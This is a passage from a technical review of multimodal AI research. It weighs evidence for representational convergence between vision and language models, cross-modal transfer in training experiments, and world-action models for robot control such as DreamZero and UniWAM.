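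The finding is also less relevant to comparisons between images and text than to comparisons between language models. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive inputs with no common form that both could preserve, so if their trained versions agree, learning is the more likely cause. Another of Usama and Chang's results is a problem for the hypothesis in general. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If models converged because they represented reality accurately, they should be most alike on the problems they get right.

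### Human preferences and unpaired translation

The agreement between image and text models depends on meaning. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) measured how well a linear function of one model's vectors predicts the other's. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees barely changed the accuracy of the prediction. Removing only the objects reduced it considerably, and removing only the background also reduced it. Scrambling the words in the captions made the text vectors harder to predict from the image vectors, so the agreement depends on more than which words are present.

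The researchers also used 1,000 cases in which a person had chosen between two images generated from the same prompt. In every pair of models tested, the preferred image was easier to predict from the prompt than the rejected one, and the prompt was easier to predict from the preferred image. They take this as evidence that the models agree on fine details. But the preferred images may contain more of what the prompts described, so coarse agreement about objects could explain the result. A parallel test with captions used CLIP's matching score instead of human judgement, so it compares the models with another model rather than with people.

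Averaging the vectors of several captions for one photograph raised agreement between the image and text models, as did averaging several generated images per caption. The gain from adding captions levelled off at about ten when predicting in one direction. Shuffled pairs showed no such gain. These results are compatible with the drop in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found when they added captions, because they kept each caption as a separate candidate neighbour. Averaging reduces the influence of details particular to each caption, such as one writer mentioning the handle and another the table, and keeps what the captions have in common.

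Koepke and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 that use no matched examples. Schnaus and others matched images with text, and Jha and others translated embeddings between models by requiring that a vector translated into another space and back return to its starting point. These methods can work only if the spaces already have similar shapes, because there are no matched examples to correct a wrong translation. Their success is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than a map learned from thousands of pairs. However, Schnaus's experiments used image collections with 100 classes, and Koepke and colleagues say that these methods do not scale to realistic data.

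### Rotating a word from one model into another

Similar patterns of distance might play no part in what the models do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared vectors that they chose for their effect on a model's output. A language model scores each word $t$ by comparing its last hidden state with an output vector $u_t$. To find the change at an earlier layer $\ell$ that would raise this score the most, the researchers compute

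$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

where $J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian, a matrix that records how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer at the same position and later ones. Adding the vector for "elephant" at layer $\ell$ makes the model more likely to produce "elephant".

They then looked for a rotation $R$ that carries one model's word vectors onto another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the words already form nearly the same shape in both models. Stacking the centred word vectors as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, an exact rotation (up to overall scale $c$) exists when

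$$Y Y^{\top} = c^2\, X X^{\top}$$

Each entry in these matrices is the dot product between two words. The researchers fitted $R$ on some words and tested it on others. Between language models, a rotated vector also reproduced many of the side effects of the receiving model's own vector, such as raising "puppy" along with "dog". The rotated vector was 92% as effective as the best unrestricted linear map.

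One test used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The team fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, excluding the test objects. They then took, for example, the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to the image patches in one half of a picture showing two dogs. Across 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in the altered half alone in 92% of tests. Using Qwen3-VL's own vectors worked in every test, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked. Three of the four language models that supplied vectors had trained only on text.

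The vector partly changes how Qwen3-VL interprets the image and partly just makes it more likely to say the new object's name. On questions that didn't name the object, such as those about its attributes, the answers fitted the new object 74% of the time, against 6% without the vector. But the model also named the new object for 26% of plain grey images. Output vectors computed without the Jacobian did nearly as well on whole images, at 78% against 84% with it, so a large part of the shared shape is already present in how models represent words at their output.

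Qwen3-VL had trained on images with text, which could have produced the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 ImageNet class names and used it to move vectors for 120 other classes between the classifiers and language models. The vectors worked in both directions in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. A word vector multiplied the odds of the matching class by about 20 relative to the others. But on a logarithmic scale, its effect on the class score was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and the equivalent figure in the other direction was 20%. About two-thirds of the rise was also shared with closely related classes. After they subtracted this shared part, the intended class ranked first among its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

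These limits fit the coarse agreement found by counting neighbours. Moving "dog" toward "elephant" crosses a wide gap between categories, and the effect is much less precise among near relatives. The rotation also needs hundreds of matched words, so it isn't translation without pairs. The classifiers never read text, but their labels are categories that people have named. DINOv2, which trained without labels, showed no such alignment in its output-directed vectors, though its ordinary embeddings do agree with those of language models. For CLIP's image encoder, the alignment disappeared once the researchers removed what its text encoder could account for. Learning to sort images into named categories may therefore produce much of the shared shape. The method is also limited because it approximates each network by its average response to small changes and mostly covers single-token words.

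### Similarity does not settle content

Even perfect similarity between two models would not establish what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) develops this objection from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a state occurs in a network whenever it receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives a badly lit picture of a horse. The state could mean "dog", in which case the response to the horse is a mistake, or it could mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlation can't resolve it, because the state correlates both with dogs and with the wider category that includes badly lit horses. Finding a second network with the same pattern of similarities wouldn't help, because the same question applies to that network.

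Many philosophers answer that content depends on function. A state means "dog" if its function is to help the system deal with dogs. In older versions of this view, functions come only from evolution, which would leave neural networks without any content. In Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour, they can also come from learning or design, provided that the state reliably contributes to success at some task. On that view, researchers need to know how later parts of the network use a state and what happens when it is wrong, and a table of similarities doesn't show either.

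The objection counts against the claim that models are converging on reality itself, which Huh and colleagues suggest when they compare their hypothesis to the idea that science converges on truth. It does not count against the more modest claim that models learn similar statistics from related data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are converging to. A vision model may place cups near saucers in its representation space because people photograph them together, and a language model may do the same because people write about them together. The two models would then agree closely without either representing what a cup is for or what happens when someone drops it.

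Murphy and Brostow's experiment partly answers the objection because it tests what the receiving model does with a vector. Qwen3-VL uses the rotated "elephant" vector to name an animal and answer questions about it, which is evidence about the vector's function as well as its position. However, these tasks only involve description, and the experiment does not test whether the same vector would change a model's prediction of what happens when the animal steps on a cup.

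## Training experiments: whether one kind of data helps another

A vision model and a language model can both represent cups as similar to saucers without either having learned from the other's data. To find out whether one kind of data improves performance on another, researchers train the same network on different mixtures of data and compare the results. They call the effect transfer, and it can be negative, meaning that adding one kind of data worsens performance on another.

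The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Let $S(a, b)$ be a network's score on some task after training on $a$ tokens of data for that task and $b$ tokens of something else. There are two natural comparisons:

$$\text{adding:}\ \ S(a,b) - S(a,0), \qquad\qquad \text{replacing:}\ \ S(a,b) - S(a+b,0)$$

Adding another kind of data to the task's own data gives the network more training overall, which may be the only reason for a gain. If the other data replaces some of the task data instead, the total stays constant, so a gain means that the other data helped more than the same amount of additional task data would have. Adding is the fairer way to test for harm, because the network still gets all the task data.

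### Gato on tasks left out of training

Reed and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They left out the data for four control tasks and pretrained 364-million-parameter versions of Gato on different mixtures of the rest. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of each missing task. The table compares these versions with a network that started from random weights.

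| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Images and text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole (Control Suite) | Best | Second | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a small margin | Second | Worse than random weights |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze (DM Lab) | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Better than random weights |
| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

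The last column isolates the effect of pretraining on images and text, which helped only in the maze, one of the four tasks. The pole and assembly tasks supply numbers instead of images, so visual pretraining had little to contribute. The maze supplies fairly natural-looking images, and Reed and colleagues suggest that skills from captioning and answering questions about photographs carried over. They attribute the failure in boxing to the game's unusual appearance, but that explanation would also have to account for why the version pretrained on other Atari games did no better.

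Training on the full dataset beat training only on data from the same domain in the first two tasks. But the full dataset includes hundreds of other control tasks as well as images and text, and the experiment did not include a model trained on all the control data alone. The advantage may therefore have come entirely from the data on other robots and games.

### Stacking blue on green

Gato's most striking fine-tuning result has the same weakness. The pretraining data included a robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green, in 2 hours and 45 minutes. They fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 60% of trials on the real robot. A baseline trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, though it would move towards the blue block and sometimes pick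 it up.

Gato's pretraining data already contained 387,000 successful stacking episodes in simulation and more than 15,000 on the real robot, so it mainly had to learn which block to pick up and where to put it. The baseline also had to learn the harder skills of grasping, lifting and balancing from the new demonstrations. To measure what language contributed, the team would have needed a version of Gato pretrained on the stacking episodes without the text and images.

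Larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to stack new shapes in simulation, and the 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than the others. This is better evidence that the network reused its earlier training than high scores on training tasks would be, because it had to adapt to new shapes. But the most useful earlier training data probably also came from stacking tasks.

### Robots built on vision-language models

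Robotics researchers soon began building on pretrained models. PaLM-E and RT-2, two Google systems from 2023, adapted large vision-language models to robotics. Szot and colleagues credit the RT-2 team with finding that a robot policy benefits when fine-tuning also includes ordinary images and text. They followed this practice with GEA, their agent for robots, games and phone apps.

For picking up objects, GEA gained more from its pretrained visual encoder than from its pretrained language model. The table extends that comparison to other tasks and adds versions of GEA that were each trained on a single domain. Scores are success rates in percent, except for the Procgen video games, where they are percentages of expert performance. CALVIN tests control of a simulated robot arm with instructions absent from the model's training data.

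| Pretrained parts | Agent data | CALVIN | Procgen | Phone apps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | All domains | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Vision and language | One domain | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| Vision only | All domains | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Language only | All domains | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Neither | All domains | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

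Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on all domains spent fewer steps on each, but it still did better in all of them. With about 200 test episodes per benchmark, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the 12.5-point gain on CALVIN is too large for that. Szot and colleagues think overlap explains the pattern of gains, since the training data contains a lot of robot manipulation and less that resembles phone apps or video games. If so, the gain on CALVIN, a robot benchmark, came from other robot data.

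The first and third rows give an estimate of what the pretrained language model adds once the visual encoder is in place. It adds 35 points on CALVIN and 22 on phone apps, where instructions vary, and nothing on Procgen, where the text consists of the game's name and a short description. The estimate includes the effect of training on images as well as text, because the language model had trained on both before it became part of GEA. In the fourth row, the language model is attached to an untrained encoder and receives images in a form it was never trained to process, so the low scores don't show that language is useless.

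### Training on everything from scratch

Starting from a pretrained language model makes it hard to tell what joint training adds, because the model already contains so much knowledge. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a transformer from random weights on text, video, captioned images and recordings of moving robots. The team, from Meta and New York University, included Yann LeCun.

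The network predicts text one token at a time, as a language model does. For images and video frames it uses flow matching, a method that turns noise into an image in small steps. If $z_0$ is the vector of a clean image patch and $\epsilon$ is random noise, training mixes the two and asks for the direction from noise to image:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{context}) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\big\|^2$$

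For a single number with a clean value of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the mixture at $t = 0.25$ is −0.1, and the correct rate of change is 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that rate for the remaining 0.75 of the path gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, the clean value. The total loss is the text loss plus three times the image loss. Unlike Gato, this network has to predict what comes next in a video.

In the main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. They measured language ability by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. On held-out web text, the network with added video had slightly lower perplexity than the one trained on text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst result,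 and the mixture of everything was slightly worse than text alone. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

Captions therefore did more harm than video, which suggests that images are not the problem. Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the style of the captions. They compared three sources of captions and found that those least like ordinary web text raised perplexity the most. Three sources is a small sample, but the explanation fits the video result, because the video came without any text.

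The test on visual questions was stricter. The researchers trained one network on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and another on 100 billion. They trained three more on the 20 billion tokens plus 80 billion tokens of another kind of data, which was plain text for one network, captioned images for another and video for the third. All three did better than the network trained on 100 billion tokens of questions, although they had a fifth as much question data.

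That is positive transfer by the replacing comparison, but it doesn't mean that each kind of data taught the network the same thing, or anything specific to images. A network that starts with random weights must learn English before it can answer a question in English, and a large body of ordinary text teaches it well. The gain from video without any text is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that general visual experience helps.

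### Predicting the view after a movement

Tong and colleagues also tested prediction of the kind that defines a world model. The network received four frames from a moving robot's camera and an action, then had to generate the view after the action:

$$p(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_1, o_2, o_3, o_4, a)$$

The researchers wrote each action as ordinary text, a string of numbers for how far the robot moves and turns, so they didn't need to change the architecture. They tested the network's predictions by using them for planning. A search procedure proposes 120 sequences of eight moves, and the network generates the views each sequence would lead to. The procedure compares the last predicted view with a picture of the goal, then looks for better sequences similar to the best ones. The score is how far the chosen path strays from the true one.

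Doubling the navigation data from 50 to 100 billion tokens reduced the error moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of other data instead reduced it more. Video without text helped most, but captioned images and even plain text also helped. Another experiment varied the share of navigation data within a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, and performance levelled off at a share of about 1%.

The paper concludes that world modelling "emerges" from general multimodal training. The experiments support part of this, and they clearly show one kind of data improving another kind of prediction. The model's predictions depend on an action. Adding general video to the training data makes them more useful for planning, and it helps more than adding the same amount of navigation data.

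"Emerges" is still too strong a word. One percent of 200 billion tokens is 2 billion tokens of navigation data, or roughly 1.5 million examples of a robot's movement and its result if each image takes 256 tokens. The network was trained directly on many examples of what the action strings mean, even if most of what it learned about scenes came from other data.

"From scratch" also needs a qualification, because only the transformer is trained from scratch. Unless the paper states otherwise, images pass through a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder that has already been trained on a huge number of captioned images. The comparisons remain fair because every mixture in a comparison uses the same encoder. But the encoder may already provide some of the benefit of joining language with vision, in which case the experiments would understate how much adding captions or text helps.

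The task is narrow. When a robot moves a short distance through a room, the main change is the camera's position. The network must predict how walls and furniture shift in view, which ordinary video shows constantly. The task doesn't require information about whether a cup is full, how hard a push would tip it, or what happens to it on the floor. Tong and colleagues also show the network following free-form commands such as "get out of the shadow!", which don't occur in the navigation data. These examples of language affecting predicted motion are interesting, but the paper gives no success rate for them.

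### When solid colours improve language

In August, several of the same researchers extended the work in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026). They kept image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on visual questions rose steadily, most of all on questions that require general knowledge or reading charts and documents. The loss on images also fell, even when the network generated them without a caption.

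Tong and colleagues had attributed the benefit for image generation to the captions, since a network that understands text better follows a caption better. That explanation doesn't cover the last result, because the network had no caption to follow. Han and colleagues take the result as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, reasoning that text may give the network a structure that also underlies images.

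Another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They trained networks on 50 billion tokens of photographs and 50 billion tokens of text, and varied the kind of text. The simplest text, single letters each repeated a few times, lowered the image loss more than real web text did. In the reverse experiment, images of a single solid colour lowered the perplexity of web text by 0.211 compared with training on text alone, and images of random noise lowered it by 0.183.

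Repeated letters contain no information about the visible world, and a solid blue square contains none about English, so at least some of the gain from a second modality must come from something other than shared knowledge, perhaps from an effect on how the shared weights train. A lower loss after adding a modality is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned about the world from it. The gains on questions that need general knowledge are stronger evidence, since a network can hardly acquire that knowledge from repeated letters.

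Realistic images had the opposite effect on text. Photographs raised its perplexity by 0.075 and video by 0.052, whereas Tong and colleagues had found a slight improvement with video. The two experiments used different videos and very different amounts of text, 50 billion tokens against 520 billion. Both effects are also tiny, and Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much perplexity varies between otherwise identical runs. The safest conclusion from the two papers is that video has little effect on text.

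Han and colleagues repeated their transfer experiments with networks that take raw pixels and found the same pattern, so text helps with visual tasks even without an encoder that has already learned from captions. This answers one doubt about Tong's results, although the repeated experiments covered answering questions about images and generating images, not navigation.

### How much of the network to share

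Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward networks but kept attention shared. Perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and image generation scores rose slightly. But the change also raised the total number of parameters from 1.5 to 2.3 billion, so the extra capacity could explain the improvement.

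The follow-up helps address that objection by comparing each design with networks trained on only one modality. The table shows how perplexity changed when the second modality was the solid-colour images.

| Parts with separate weights for each modality | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | +0.272 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 |
| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 |
| Everything | About 0 |

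With separate feed-forward networks, each text token passes through as many weights as it would in a network trained only on text, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain over that baseline. A network that shared all its weights between text and images did worse than networks trained on either alone, while sharing no weights removed both the harm and the benefit. This result comes from artificially simple data. With real photographs, the benefit was too small to outweigh the competition between text and images.

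A network can also learn what to share. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Tong and colleagues used 256 experts with 16 active at a time. This lowered perplexity to 12.49 and improved image generation compared with a fixed division, using the same computation per token but far more parameters in total.

The router received no labels marking which tokens were text, yet most experts came to specialise in one modality. Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision experts and experts that served both modalities became more common in later layers. That order resembles the late merging of text and images that Nikankin and colleagues found in vision-language models. The router also selected nearly the same experts when the network described an image as when it generated one, with a correlation of at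 least 0.90 in every layer. The two tasks may still use different information, since one expert can do several things.

Text and images also compete because they need different amounts of data. For a computing budget $C$, Tong and colleagues estimated the best number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$:

$$N \propto C^{a}, \quad D \propto C^{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \propto N^{b/a}$$

For text, $a$ is 0.47 and $b$ is 0.53, so data and parameters should grow at similar rates. For images, $a$ is 0.37 and $b$ is 0.63, so data should grow faster than parameters. The ideal ratio of image data to text data therefore rises with network size, in proportion to about $N^{0.57}$. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies it by 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 51. A team would have to train the network on too few images or on far more text than it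 needs.

With a mixture of experts, the exponents for text change to 0.41 and 0.59, closer to the 0.36 and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation, the ratio would grow only about tenfold between 1 billion and a trillion active parameters. These are long extrapolations from much smaller networks, and a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the ratio at a trillion parameters.

Han and colleagues add that images should enter training early. With a total budget of 1 trillion tokens, networks that trained longer on text alone before receiving images had lower visual scores. Much of this drop could be due to having less visual data, since the network that began with both modalities trained on 500 billion visual tokens and the one that waited longest trained on 100 billion.

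A second experiment removed that difference by giving every network the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after the text-only phase. The longer a network had trained on text alone, the less attention it gave to image tokens and the weaker the output of its visual feed-forward networks. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Their explanation is that a network already good at text learns to rely on it. The measurements describe activity inside the network, so they make this explanation plausible but don't establish how much accuracy is lost as a result.

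### Whether learning to draw improves understanding

A network that draws a cup at the edge of a table must determine where the cup goes, how large it is and which objects block others from view. It seems reasonable to expect that learning to do this would also help the network answer questions about pictures. Researchers can test this with unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images.

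Han and colleagues added as many as 200 billion tokens of image generation data to 50 billion tokens of image understanding data and found no clear change in visual question answering. Understanding data, however, markedly improved generation. To look for finer effects, they used synthetic scenes of simple coloured objects and removed one concept, such as yellow, from the data for one task while keeping it in the data for the other.

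Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer directly between understanding and drawing. A network that had answered questions about yellow objects but never drawn one drew them no better than a network with no yellow in its training data. Understanding did help drawing for spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects, but drawing helped understanding only for numbers, and only slightly.

Drawing did have a benefit, however, which showed only when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on data that included the missing colour or shape. Networks that had drawn it before learned to answer questions about it faster, and their average accuracy during fine-tuning was 0.13 to 0.27 higher than that of networks new to the concept.

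Results from existing unified models are less encouraging. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unified models with the vision-language models on which they were built, using 3,000 questions for which a drawing might help, such as geometry problems, mazes and jigsaw puzzles. The unified models generally did worse, even when they answered without drawing anything. Asking them to draw a picture first usually lowered their scores further, because errors in the picture led to wrong answers. There were consistent gains, however, on some spatial tasks, on visual illusions and on puzzles that take several rounds.

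Wen and colleagues attribute the overall loss to interference between the two objectives. They reject forgetting as an explanation because the unified models also trained on large amounts of understanding data. But that data may have been worse than what the original model received, so forgetting remains possible. Some unified models also had no matching original, so the researchers substituted the closest available one. The benchmark is good evidence about the unified models built by early 2026, but it can't isolate the effect of learning to draw.

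Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) published a more controlled study, *UMM-JEPA*, in November. They started every network from the same small language model and, in the versions compared here, the same SigLIP 2 encoder. Some networks learned only to interpret images. Others also learned to generate them in one of three forms: discrete codes, the compressed vectors used by image generators, or the features that SigLIP 2 would produce for the image. The table gives average scores before and after the same instruction fine-tuning on nine visually demanding benchmarks, including charts, documents, counting and locating objects.

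| What the network learned to generate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7 | 54.7 |
| Discrete codes | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Compressed vectors | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| SigLIP 2 features | 53.8 | 58.4 |

The networks that generated images were trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of image-text data. A network that only wrote captions still scored 45.7 when trained on the same data, so the data alone explains none of the gain. Zhou and colleagues argue that generation helps when the network learns to generate the same representation it uses for understanding.

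Their results before fine-tuning hardly support that emphasis. All three targets raised the score by at least 6 points, and SigLIP 2 features had only a small lead, part of which came from an additional reconstruction task. After fine-tuning, the gain from codes and compressed vectors shrinks to 0.7 points, while the gain from SigLIP 2 features is still 3.7. This shrinkage may also explain why Han and colleagues, who measured visual question answering after fine-tuning, found no benefit from generation.

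The prediction target that worked is a description of a still image. Learning to predict this description from a caption makes a network better at identifying what a picture contains, which is a different task from predicting how the scene will look after someone pushes a cup.

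## Robot systems that predict and act with one network

Gato's loss excluded its robots' camera images and sensor readings, so the network was never trained to predict what a command would do. RoboCat, a robot-control network that DeepMind presented in 2023, included the images in its loss. It kept Gato's general design but added a pretrained image tokenizer, which turns each picture into numbered codes that the output layer can select. RoboCat learned to predict the next action and the image codes five timesteps ahead. The gap was needed because consecutive frames look almost the same, so a network could predict the next frame well by copying the current one.

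DeepMind reported that training RoboCat to predict images improved its performance with this tokenizer. When controlling a robot, however, RoboCat produced commands directly from recent images and a picture of the goal, without generating future frames or comparing possible actions.

World-action models predict future observations together with the actions to take. Most start from a video generator pretrained on web footage.

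### Which distribution a network learns

Let $o$ be the current view, $o'$ the future views, $l$ a written instruction and $a$ the future actions. Four kinds of network differ in what they take as input and what they predict.

| Network | Distribution | For a cup on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only policy | $p(a \mid o, l)$ | How to push the cup, as instructed |
| Simulator | $p(o' \mid o, a)$ | Where the cup goes after a given push |
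| Inverse dynamics model | $p(a \mid o, o')$ | Which push turns one view into another |
| World-action model | $p(o', a \mid o, l)$ | A push together with the view it should produce |

Most action-only policies are now vision-language-action models, which build on a pretrained vision-language model. A planner can use a separate simulator to try several pushes and keep the best, as Tong and colleagues did in their navigation experiment.

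A world-action model doesn't necessarily allow such comparisons. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and split its joint distribution into two factors. Leaving out the robot's own state and earlier frames, these are

$$p(o', a \mid o, l) = p(o' \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, o')$$

The factor for the video contains no action. It predicts what the camera will see if the robot carries out the instruction, and the other factor works out which movements would produce that video. In principle the joint distribution also contains a simulator:

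$$p(o' \mid o, a, l) = \frac{p(o', a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o, l)}$$

But the division is reliable only for actions that are reasonably likely in the training data, and expert recordings contain few clumsy pushes. A world-action model can therefore perform well even if it cannot predict the effects of every action it is given.

Some networks are also trained directly as simulators. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a family of models for text, images, video, sound and actions that can take any of the four roles in the table. The role depends on which tokens the network receives clean and which it has to recover from noise. Cosmos 3 acts as a simulator when the actions are clean and the future frames are noisy, and as a world-action model when both are noisy. *WorldBagel* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses separate branches instead. One branch chooses the actions from the current view and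 the instruction, and the other generates the frames that should follow from those actions. The generated frames do not affect the choice of actions.

### UniWAM step by step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniWAM*, combine a world-action model with a vision-language model. Given the current view $o$, the instruction $l$ and the robot's state $s$ (such as its joint positions), the network learns

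$$p(y, o', a \mid o, s, l)$$

where $y$ is text, either an answer to a question or a description of the movement in words.

Three experts, each with its own weights, handle the three outputs. The reasoner is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, the world generator is a pretrained video model with 5 billion, and a third network predicts actions. They exchange information through joint attention. In every layer, each expert converts each of its tokens into three vectors of a common size $d$: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted sum $r_i$ of the values of all tokens, whichever expert they belong to:

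$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_n m_{in}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The mask $m_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ may use information from token $j$, and 0 otherwise. A token for a gripper command can therefore use the word "cup", the part of the image where the cup is, and the unfinished prediction of where the cup will be. Each expert then processes only its own tokens, much as in Tong and colleagues' network with separate feed-forward weights.

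At run time, a control cycle goes as follows.

1. The reasoner encodes the current view and the instruction.
2. A frozen autoencoder compresses the current view for the world generator. This part stays clean, while random noise fills the places of the future frames.
3. The action predictor receives the robot's state and a rough draft of the coming commands.
4. The experts process these tokens together and output a direction of change for the frames and for the commands. The system moves both a small step in that direction and repeats until the noise is gone.
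5. The robot carries out the commands, and the cycle starts again from a new view.

The draft in step 3 is the robot's most recent series of commands with a little noise added, whereas other flow-matching policies start from pure noise. Suppose a motor's last command was 0.20 and the right next one is 0.26. The network has to move the value about 0.06 from the draft, but 1.36 from a random starting value of −1.10. The shorter path needs fewer steps. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, starting from past commands raised average success from 64.8% to 69.7%. Adding extra noise to the future frames during training, so that the actions rely less on precise predictions, raised it to 71.3%.

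Each expert trains on a different mix of data. Questions about images train only the reasoner. First-person videos of people train the reasoner and the world generator but not the action predictor, because measurements of human hands are too imprecise to serve as motor commands. Robot recordings train all three.

This arrangement makes it possible to test whether training on one kind of data improves results on another. With robot recordings alone, success on RoboTwin averaged 67.5%. Adding 8.3 million question-answer pairs changed the average to 67.1%, adding human video raised it to 71.3%, and adding both raised it to 71.7%. The question-answer pairs therefore contributed almost nothing on this benchmark, which doesn't test language much. Human video helped, but it also doubled the hours of demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show whether it helps more than additional robot data would.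 With less than about 1,000 hours of data, adding human video made the results worse.

Chen and colleagues tested their own model, UniWAM, on a real two-armed robot against π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Over four tasks that test understanding of instructions, they report 67.5% success for UniWAM and 54.4% for π0.5. UniWAM attempted the right action on the right object 82.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for π0.5. The difference was small in tidying a desk, a six-stage task in which UniWAM completed 5.0 stages and π0.5 completed 4.8.

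UniWAM also handled unfamiliar scenes well in simulation. After training only in tidy scenes, it succeeded in 68.3% of RoboTwin trials with random clutter, backgrounds and table heights, while π0.5 succeeded in 46.0%. But GigaBrain-0.7, which the same comparison lists as a vision-language-action model, reached 67.9%, so a model may not need to predict video to be this robust. UniWAM's ablation experiments don't test this, because they vary the data, the reasoner's training and the starting point for actions but always keep the video prediction.

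### DreamZero and Cosmos 3 on real robots

DreamZero was tested in places and with objects absent from its robot data. The tests used two robots, the two-armed AgiBot G1 and the single-armed Franka, with a separate model trained for each. DreamZero was compared with π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which had both already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. "New" tasks required motions absent from the training data, such as untying shoelaces or ironing. The task progress score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

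| Test | Trials per model | DreamZero | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks, progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks, progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks, progress | 40 | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks, full success | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The models' progress on the AgiBot differed widely, but full success on the Franka was rare for all of them, and the rates of 22.5% and 12.5% represent only nine and five completed attempts. "Zero-shot" in the paper's title refers only to the robot data, and the video generator may well have been trained on web footage of people untying shoelaces.

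Video without recorded actions also improved control. Adding 12 minutes of human video or 20 minutes of video from another robot raised DreamZero's performance on new tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. This is positive transfer from one modality to another. Extra training is unlikely to explain the gain, because so little video was added.

DreamZero's predictions and actions agree closely. Ye and colleagues found that most failures began with an incorrect video prediction, which the robot then followed. To keep errors from building up, the system replaces its predicted frames with real camera images after each series of actions. They also cut the time to generate each series of actions from 5.7 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

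Unlike π0.5 and GR00T, DreamZero started from a model trained on video instead of still images and text, and it predicts the future while acting. Its architecture is also different. Any of these differences could account for its lead.

The ranking also depends on the test. *UniW(A)M* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to UniWAM, compared DreamZero and π0.5 on folding clothes, folding boxes and clearing a table, with 20 trials per task. DreamZero succeeded in 53.3% of trials and π0.5 in 65.0%. The trials used standard conditions, where a good prior for unfamiliar motions matters less, and both models were competitors of Xu and colleagues' own system.

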